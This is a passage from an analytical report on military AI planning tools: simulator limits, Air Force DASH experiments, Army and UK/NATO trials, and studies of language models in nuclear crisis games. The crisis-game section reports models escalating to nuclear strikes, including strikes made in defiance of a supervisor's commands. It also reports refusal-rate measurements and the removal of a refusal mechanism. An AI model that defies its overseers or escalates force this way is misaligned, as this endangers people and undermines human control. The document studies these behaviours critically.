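Most of these planners receive far more information than a real staff would have. COA-GPT received the exact position of every enemy unit, and the planner in *IFPV* starts with both sides' positions, health and ammunition. Developers can make the data less reliable, as Bagci and colleagues did in one scenario by giving the programs the wrong location for an enemy site. But they have to choose the errors, and roughly how large they are, in advance. A planner may cope well with a position that is off by 30 km and still fail when a whole unit is missing from the data.

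Deception is harder to reproduce, because a capable enemy studies what the planner is likely to believe. A simulator can contain only the kinds of decoys its builders included. The Zhengzhou team lists deception detection and operations across several domains as future work. The scored tests in this section cover mainly ground and air combat. COA-Bench includes cyber actions as plan items with numerical values, but doesn't simulate them on a network. None of the tests shows whether an agent can fit a cyber operation, a satellite pass and a landing into one workable schedule.

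Simulators usually represent politics as a fixed rule, if at all, such as the closed airspace in the tests by Bagci and colleagues. None of the scoring formulas covers a government that withdraws permission halfway through an operation. In the island evacuation described earlier, a plan that depends on the government extending the cyber team's permission would score as well as one that doesn't, unless somebody had programmed the simulated government to refuse.

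The simulator can also be wrong about the things it does include. The one Corbett used can't show soldiers taking cover in buildings or calling for artillery, so a plan that relies on either will get the wrong score. Default settings can hide failures. The wargame that Bagci and colleagues used normally sends aircraft home when their fuel runs low. The team switched this off because it would have cut some missions short and concealed plans that left aircraft without enough fuel.

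While building COA-Bench, Vidra and colleagues tested whether the framing of a scenario affected their results and found a change of exactly zero. The software had stored the framing setting but never used it, and the result could have been mistaken for proof that the planners were robust. The team noticed the fault because the benchmark records settings, plans and scores separately. After they fixed it, framing did affect the results. Other developers could look for similar faults by changing something that should matter, such as halving the fuel supply, and checking that the score changes.

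## Experiments with military planners

Simulators can score thousands of software-written plans but can't show how officers will work with the software. The US Air Force has published results from a series of experiments that gave military personnel and planning tools the same kinds of problems. Smaller trials by the US Army, the UK and NATO cover other parts of the planning process.

### The Air Force's first two experiments

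The Air Force calls its series of experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. A "course of action" in these experiments is therefore much smaller than a joint campaign plan. It might set out how a bomber will reach one target and which tankers, jammers and escorts it needs.

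| Experiment | What the tools did | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Probably recommended actions against a target | "Seven-fold" faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 10 options in 8 seconds; people took 16 minutes for 3 | "On par" with people, but with some subtle errors |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Built courses of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
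| MASH, first half of 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One captain's estimate | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and built courses of action | None | None |

The published accounts don't specify how many of the tools used language models or worked as agents. Some may have been conventional optimisation programs, so the results are evidence about planning software in general.

Little is public about DASH-1. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment with US and Canadian personnel but gives no measurements. The "seven-fold" figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which attributes it to the Air Force.

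The same article reports the best-known result from DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude (no connection to the AI model) told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making them about 400 times as fast per plan. But he said that some of the tools' plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. It takes expertise to notice that a camera won't see through the forecast cloud. General Claude blamed the two-week development time and expected later tools to make fewer mistakes.

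The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be right, because people make mistakes too, but neither gives the human error rate. The only percentages concern one case, in which changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, not a test result.

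The reported numbers of options are hard to reconcile. According to the U.S. Department of War, the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At the speed General Claude gave, a human team would write about 11 plans in an hour, so 6,000 would be more than 500 times as many. The 30-fold figure may be an average across all the tools or come from a different comparison.

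It is also unclear how a commander would use 6,000 solutions, or about 300 for each problem. Many of the 300 may have been minor variations. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would contain a mistake. The published times appear to cover only how long the software took to produce a plan, not how long someone would need to check it.

### People against the best tool

The task in DASH-3 was harder for both people and machines. Personnel from the US, Canada and the UK had to put together sequences of actions across several domains. Some problems were familiar Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

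In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said the machines took "under one minute" and were "up to 90% faster than traditional methods".

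The two descriptions of speed don't match exactly. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, but finishing in under a minute requires a cut of at least 95%. Either way, the tools were at least ten times as fast as people at this step. If "90% faster" instead means working at 1.9 times the speed, the task would still take ten minutes. The figures may come from different tools or problems, but the account includes no explanation.

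The comparison of quality needs more careful interpretation because it has several limits, which Ohlund explained in a follow-up interview included in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% seems to describe the human participants as a whole. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the best human team's score. Picking the best tool after the test also favours whichever tool was lucky. If seven equally good tools each had an 85% chance of solving any one problem, and each tried 20 problems, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of them scored 95% or more. Luck can't easily explain such a large gap between the tool and the humans, but it may have added a few points. A commander who buys one of the other tools can't assume that it will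 do as well.

The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants' 48% score could therefore be an average of very different results on different problems. If half the problems were familiar, for example, they might have scored 66% on those and 30% on the rest. Unfamiliar problems don't make the test unfair, since real wars produce them too, but a real headquarters would usually have an electronic warfare specialist to ask.

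Participants normally use classified networks with real performance data. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. This let six companies take part, but the human planners had to work without figures and systems they knew well.

**Data preparation.** People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The published times don't appear to include this work. In a real operation the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to repeat at least part of the preparation.

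The human planners often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Some of the gap may reflect memory rather than tactical judgment, and a well-organised reference screen might have closed part of it. A follow-up experiment could measure how much the AI's planning adds by giving one group of planners the cleaned-up data with a search tool and another group the same data with the AI.

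The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A closed airfield tests whether a tool can change a route, but not whether it accounts for how cloud affects a sensor. General Claude described an error of that second kind after DASH-2, and DASH-3 may have given the tools fewer chances to repeat it.

DASH-3 tested one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. Saving 18 minutes on that step matters much less if the other 12 take three hours in total than if they take ten minutes.

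Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, which is encouraging, but a plan without invented facts can still fail if it sends too few tankers. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a good starting point, so a plan can apparently count as viable and still need human work.

The published accounts also don't describe who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. The result is still impressive, because the best tool beat trained people on both speed and validity under the same deadline. It shows that software can do very well at this step when someone has prepared the data, but not how well an ordinary tool would do with a headquarters' messy records.

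### Combining the tools

The first three experiments tested separate steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a larger experiment, MASH, that joined three steps. For an enemy radar, the first tool might recommend jamming or destroying it. The second would rank the aircraft or other systems that could carry out each option, and the third would add the support the top choices need, such as tankers and escorts.

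Six companies and a military team built the tools, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator" that let the tools exchange data and gave users the same screen whichever tool was running. This orchestrator is a software interface, unlike the orchestrator agents described earlier, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that it plans anything itself.

The main published figure is one participant's recollection. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in that time. That would be roughly ten minutes each. By then, however, the team had practised for a week, and the developers had been changing the software in response to complaints. Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week, but gives no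 measurements. A comparison team that practised for the same week without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from the software.

Error rates matter more here than in the earlier experiments, because a mistake in the first tool's output passes to the second and third. Three tools that were each right 70% of the time would all be right only 34% of the time if their errors were independent. The Air Force published no error rate for any of the tools or for the combined system.

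MASH also involved the problem of authority described in the first section. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber operation. The software is meant to prepare such options so that the right commander can choose. The account doesn't cover how often the tools identified the right commander, or whether anyone tested this.

In July 2026 the Air Force ran another DASH in which a member of the Space Force led the crew. According to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The laboratory's orchestrator again connected the companies' products. Because the government owns the orchestrator, the Air Force can in principle replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest, which reduces dependence on a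 single supplier. A replacement would still need testing with the other tools.

The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement in real time, which is a harder test than the fixed political limits in most simulators. The organisers also compared runs without the companies' tools to runs with them, and software measured each run as it happened. The results must therefore exist, but Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, publishes none of these figures:

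- how long the crew took with and without the tools
- how many courses of action it produced
- what share of them were viable
- how many errors the tools made, and how many the crew caught
- how the companies' tools differed from one another

Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the laboratory, said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain. Air and space officers both have to sort through a lot of information quickly, but a tool that plans well for aircraft won't necessarily plan well for satellites, whose orbits limit when they can be useful. Separate results for air and space problems would help show whether it does.

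### Mission analysis with 14 students or two

The DASH tools started with a defined problem, but a staff first has to work out what the problem is. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a test of that earlier step at the US Army Command and General Staff College, where Weist is an instructor and Kepley was a student.

A group of 14 students analysed a training scenario in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two other students built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to produce a parallel briefing:

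1. The **overall agent** read the scenario, the doctrine and the commander's guidance. It listed tasks, limits, assumptions, available forces and risks.
2. The **intelligence agent** read only the base order, the intelligence annex and relevant doctrine. It described the terrain and the enemy, and listed gaps in the intelligence.
3. The **combined agent** worked like an executive officer. It merged the first two agents' results into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action.
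4. The **briefing agent** turned everything into slides.

The agents ran on models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the agents' instructions because it wanted to avoid bias in the instructions.

| | Conventional staff | Staff with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 14 | 2 |
| Reported time | About 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Breakdown | 4.5 hours of analysis, 0.5 of slides, 0.5 of rehearsal | 1 hour of set-up, 1 of production |
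| Person-hours | 70 | 4 |

The conventional staff's times add up to 5.5 hours, not the reported 5. The reported total may leave out rehearsal. That would make the comparison fairer, since the article mentions no rehearsal by the other team. Counting all 5.5 hours would raise the conventional staff's work to 77 person-hours.

On these figures, the agents cut the elapsed time by 60% and the person-hours by about 94%. The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because it is calculated as if all 14 students worked the whole time, when some may have been waiting for others. The test also changed both the size of the team and its use of AI. Two students working without agents would have been slower per task, but they would have spent much less time coordinating than 14 did. The test did not include such a pair, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the agents.

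Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30% with visuals included. If all the slides that relied on visuals scored 30%, they would have to make up half the briefing to bring the overall score down to 60%.

Leaving out those slides removes a large part of the job. The agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words, but they couldn't draw the maps. A commander deciding where to cross a river needs to see how crossing sites, roads and likely enemy positions relate to one another. Newer models would probably handle maps better, but this test doesn't measure that.

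The agents did better with text. Weist and Kepley found their problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students' versions. The agents also produced solid lists of tasks. But the briefing lacked a risk assessment, which Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the instructions. The briefing agent received only the other agents' results, not the original scenario. This kept its job simple, but it could not detect when the earlier agents had left something out.

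The rating is a weak measure. The authors appear to have scored the briefings themselves, and they don't describe any outside or blind raters. A score of 100% meant an exact match with the human product, so an agent could lose points for being better than the students. The article has no scores for separate criteria, such as how many of the order's tasks each team found. This was also a single trial with one scenario, and a different pair of students might have needed much longer than an hour to set up the agents.

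Even so, the agents may have saved useful time. The two students finished three hours before the conventional staff, which would have left them six person-hours to draw maps and add the risk assessment. The test didn't include that work, so it doesn't show whether six person-hours would have been enough.

Weist and Kepley acknowledge the risks of lost skills and hidden disagreements discussed earlier. They argue that training and human review would address both, and that officers could spend the time saved on harder questions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A simple test would be to change the scenario after the briefing, for example by closing a bridge, and see which group adapted its analysis faster.

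### The claim of 36% faster mission analysis

*Media Monitor* reports the most promising-sounding result, which is also the hardest to examine. In an independent test by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Its summary connects the figure to Scale AI's eBook, which covers Thunderforge.

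Control groups would make this a better design than the staff college's single comparison. But the summary doesn't name the research organisation, and no public report of the test has surfaced. Several basic facts are therefore unknown:

- how many teams took part, and how experienced they were
- whether the control groups used ordinary software or worked mostly by hand
- whether the 36% includes time for loading data and checking the agents' work
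- who judged quality, and whether they knew which teams had used AI
- how much the results varied between teams
- which version of the software the teams used

The number of teams matters because planning speed varies so much between them. With only two teams on each side of the comparison, one unusually quick team could account for most of the difference. The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. A ten-hour analysis would take 6.4 hours if it means 36% less time, but about 7.4 hours if it means 36% more work per hour.

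Scale AI's download page for the eBook also overstates the result, offering to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The 36% reduction was for mission analysis, which is only one of the seven planning steps. If mission analysis took 30 hours of a 100-hour planning process, the reduction would save about 11 hours, or 11% of the total. The agents might speed up the other steps too, but the reported test doesn't show that.

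Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition*, published in July 2026 to persuade European governments to adopt similar systems, doesn't give the 36% figure or any other test result. It describes agents as "already proven in pilot command and control systems" in the US but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. Scale AI was more cautious in a June 2026 blog post, arguing that the Pentagon still had to learn where AI adds value to planning.

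A 36% saving is believable. It is well below the 60% reduction at the staff college, but an experienced staff might well benefit less than students do. However, the figure is a supplier's claim about another organisation's experiment. Until that organisation publishes its methods, the figure deserves less weight than a result that outsiders can check.

### The British and NATO trials

The UK's Machine Speed Command and Control project studied a less routine part of planning, the operational level, where a headquarters turns strategic aims into major operations. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues describe tests of two language-model tools in January and March 2024. Two former military planners worked through the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily with the tools, which could search documents about the operation.

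The first tool, the Stakeholder Mapper, listed the people and groups with an interest in an event and described what each wanted. The idea comes from a diagram in which a child sees a pig as a pet, a vet sees it as a patient and a farmer sees it as income. In a real operation, planners might use such a tool to work out who would react to an election or a landing. It took 10 to 15 minutes to answer, and the planners kept working while they waited. It found stakeholders they hadn't considered, and its chart led them to discuss more "what if" questions.

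The second tool suggested decisive conditions, meaning circumstances or events that would give a commander a marked advantage. The planners found some of its ideas new and useful, but others seemed less relevant or belonged to small-unit tactics rather than a major operation. The team had wanted the tool to start from the critical vulnerabilities that planners identify earlier in the process, but lacked enough data on them, so the tool worked mainly from the desired end state.

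The planners called the results too deductive. For example, a tool that starts from the goal "the island is secure" may suggest "the ports are secure", which breaks the goal into parts without showing how to achieve it. Although the tool saved the planners some analysis, they had to spend extra time working out where the suggestions came from and which ones to use.

Turner and colleagues noticed that the planners had fewer doubts about the Stakeholder Mapper than about the second tool. They suggest this was because the Stakeholder Mapper did an analyst's job, while the second tool did the planners' own. Experts may be better at spotting mistakes in work they know how to do. If so, the planners' greater confidence in the Stakeholder Mapper wouldn't mean it was more accurate.

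The team argues that usefulness is a better standard than accuracy for this kind of planning, because complex problems have no single correct answer. This makes sense for generating ideas, because if a tool suggests an irrelevant stakeholder, the planners only lose a minute discussing it. It makes less sense for facts that a plan depends on, such as how many ships a port can hold. Operational planning uses both ideas and facts, so a tool would need to make clear which it is giving.

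The evidence for the tools is weak. Both planners belonged to the research team. They had already led a week of planning for the same invasion and had produced some of the material that the tools used. The software that passed requests between the planners and the tools wasn't finished, so team members did part of its work. The researchers used no numerical scores and had no separate group plan without AI. They conclude that planners and agents together did better than either would have done alone, but they base this on observation and discussion.

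Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the evaluation exploratory and suggest that the next one use a new scenario, planners who haven't seen it before, and time pressure. The models are also old. The team evaluated the Stakeholder Mapper with Falcon 40B, an open model far weaker than those available in 2026. These specific mistakes may no longer occur, but it is probably still difficult to get planners to write down their reasoning for a tool to use.

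NATO has published even less about its trial of Onebrief, a web-based planning tool. NATO ACT, the alliance's command for developing future capabilities, had planners try it on unclassified scenarios. According to the project summary, the tool met the participants' planning needs in one place, and they liked how quickly its developers responded to feedback. The summary doesn't include times, error rates or the number of participants.

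The summary also describes Onebrief as a collaborative planning tool and doesn't mention agents. A shared workspace can save time by keeping everyone on the same version of a plan, even if no AI writes it. The trial is therefore better evidence of what NATO planners want from software than of what agents can do. The summary stresses that such a tool has to work in degraded conditions and for staffs who speak different languages. There are no published results from the American experiments on either requirement.

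## How language models behave in simulated crises

The trials in the previous section measured how fast officers and software produced plans and, in some cases, whether the plans were workable. They didn't measure whether a tool recommends too much or too little force. Researchers have mostly studied that question by having language models lead imaginary countries through a crisis. The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London.

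### The first escalation studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models play invented nations that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

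*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is one of the few studies to compare models with humans. Models and national-security experts responded to a simulated US–China crisis, with no nuclear options available to either group. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes a milder conclusion, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

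### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Payne argued that single decisions and simplified games can't show how reputations develop during a crisis, and built a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while State Beta had a much larger army (140 divisions to 16). Each turn had three phases:

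1. **Reflection:** the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast:** it predicted the opponent's next action.
3. **Decision:** it announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Another 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's cities. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated the action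 by up to three steps, and only the side responsible knew the escalation was unintended.

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appeared 14 times, because it played both sides in the game against itself.

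| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat against cities or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Full nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves.

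Two results are easy to confuse because both came to 95%, or 20 of the 21 games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The other result is the share of games in which at least one side reached the level of a tactical strike. That count appears to include threats against cities, which rank higher on the escalation ladder than a tactical strike but don't involve firing a weapon, so the share of games in which a side actually used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower.

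No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

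GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often under a deadline. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one 20-turn game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had a record of threatening more than it did, and predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into full nuclear war.

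### How much the game itself explains

The rules favoured escalation. A side that conceded would lose ground unless its opponent conceded more, and none of the conditions for winning or losing counted deaths. Some briefings also encouraged it, with one stating that success required "decisive nuclear action" and another that appearing weak would make allies defect. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with their own scenarios, so the wording of those scenarios may explain part of GPT-5.2's change.

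The rules alone can't explain how the models behaved, because different models acted differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, instead let models write their own moves and set their own goals in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The models avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and can't tell whether the open-ended moves or the lack of assigned goals explains the difference from Payne's results. They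 estimate that a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario could separate the two effects.

This finding offers limited reassurance for military planning, because a planning agent always has a goal in the mission its commander gives it. If explicit goals do cause escalation, the agent's situation is closer to League and Dawson's third game than to the two peaceful ones.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Published work on nuclear strategy says much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings that never enter the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, made a similar point in remarks reported by The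 Decoder: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." Training data and game rules could both contribute, and nobody has measured how much each matters.

Other simulations have been less violent. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes model-run crises that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and in which any nuclear use was usually limited. The design of Payne's simulation made such endings unlikely, since every game produced a winner.

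### What later tests changed

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Payne's game with models released since the study. Two later studies included some models slightly newer than Payne's, but their tests were much shorter.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The team comes from CSIS, the think tank behind the staff designs discussed earlier, and from Scale AI, which sells planning agents to the military. Scale AI argues in *Introducing NDM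 Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

The answers were also unstable. The team put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference could be sound strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and that their design can't separate strategy from bias.

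Touchent's test had one decision, the last move of a board game. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. When asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs if its side would otherwise lose, but never if the sides were level or its side was ahead.

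Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate varied with language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up test with English instructions, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. Most of the other models launched almost every time in any language. A multinational headquarters could therefore get different advice from the same model depending on the language the model reasons in, although nobody has tested this with ordinary plans.

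### When a model refuses

A model can also fail by refusing to help. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

The best-known figures on how often language models refuse military questions come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the team put them to 31 public models. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with a median of about 65%. Some models also gave evasive or blank answers.

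Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* presents the worst model's score as evidence that well-known models in general reject military commands about 98% of the time. The test used questions, not commands, and the veterans chose ones that a model was likely to refuse, so the results don't show how often models refuse military work in general. GPT-4.1 refused 87% of these questions, yet agents running on equivalent models wrote most of a mission-analysis briefing in the staff college experiment described earlier.

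All 20 authors work for EdgeRunner AI, including its founder, Tyler Saltsman. The company sells military models and agents, so it benefits if armed forces believe that general-purpose models won't cooperate. It also hasn't released the 221 questions, which makes the result hard to check. Still, the paper includes an unflattering result for EdgeRunner. The company's own model, which *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents as competitive with GPT-5, refused 96.7% of the questions.

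FitzGerald and colleagues then altered that model by removing an internal pattern associated with harmful requests. The share of questions it answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. They want military models that never refuse. Such a model would also answer a request for an unlawful plan, so a person or another program would have to catch the plan.

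A planner who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. The test searched replies for phrases such as "I can't" and didn't grade the quality of the other replies, so it couldn't show whether models quietly give worse answers on military work.

### What carries over to planning

GPT-5.2 took part in four of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
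|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 9 of 14 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game that a launch would win | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer soldiers' questions | Refused 95% |

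The studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the differing results show why a single test can't establish that a model is aggressive or restrained. An armed force would have to test the system it plans to use, with the instructions, documents and tools the system would have in practice.

The right amount of force is also hard to determine. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test, and there is no war between nuclear powers to use as a comparison. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, historical decisions and mathematically optimal play, but none of these would fully solve the problem.

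Unlike the leaders in these games, most planning agents draft or compare options for a commander. Much of their work, such as matching tankers to aircraft, involves no judgement about how much force to use. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a war. That limits what historians or strategists can learn from Payne's game, but a headquarters that uses a model in its planning still needs to know how the model behaves.

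The results apply most directly when a model plays the enemy. Suppose a staff wants to know whether a blockade would make an adversary withdraw. If the model playing the adversary never concedes, the blockade will fail in every run, and the staff may needlessly choose a more violent plan. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game.

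Country names can also affect a model's decisions. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery about to fire on its country, at the cost of enemy civilians' lives. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States against China, and in none when the roles were reversed. This was an informal test on a personal website, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show the same sensitivity to the enemy's nationality. Even so, a simulated enemy that holds back against one country would make that country's plans look safer than they are. Planning staff could check for this by swapping the names and running the game again.

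The risk grows when a model also acts as umpire, because its text then determines what each side attempts and what results. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run this way should inform planning without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that it is safe for that purpose. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in the models.

The first concern with agents that rank options is that they may leave out choices such as a pause or a limited concession. A commander can't choose an option that isn't on the list, so a headquarters could require at least one of this kind. A fixed list can also exclude something the model would have suggested. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a few arms-control questions that otherwise offered only cooperation or refusal, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating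 under certain conditions.

Deadlines also need testing because military orders often include them. A staff could submit the same problem with and without its deadline and check whether the deadline makes the agent's first choice more forceful. It could also repeat each request several times, reordering the options each time. If the agent recommends an airstrike in three runs and a blockade in two, the commander should see that split, since a single run would show only one of them as the recommendation. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI can amplify decision-makers' own blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis, so the summary of the split should be short enough to read at a glance.

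## Use by military commands

US headquarters now use AI in real operations, mainly to find targets, share data and summarise reports. There is little public evidence that a command has carried out a campaign plan drafted by an AI agent. Companies and officials often overstate how far along a system is, so the table separates announcements and trials from use on real missions.

| System | Main task | Status in late 2026 | Best public evidence |
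|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Draft, criticise and wargame plans | Trial at two commands | Officials' accounts of 2025 exercises |
| Agent Network | Turn intelligence into options for commanders | Announced, still in development | Official press release |
| Maven Smart System | Find targets and match weapons to them | Operational | Testimony and commanders' statements |
| Claude within Maven | Analyse targets, simulate scenarios | Reported use in the Iran war | Press reports and commentary |
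| Transportation Command's apps | Summarise cables and movements | Operational | Interview with a named official |
| Army cyber agents | Defend networks | Limited use on a live network | Commander's public remarks |
| COA-GPT | Write tactical courses of action | Trial | Army account of an exercise |

### Thunderforge

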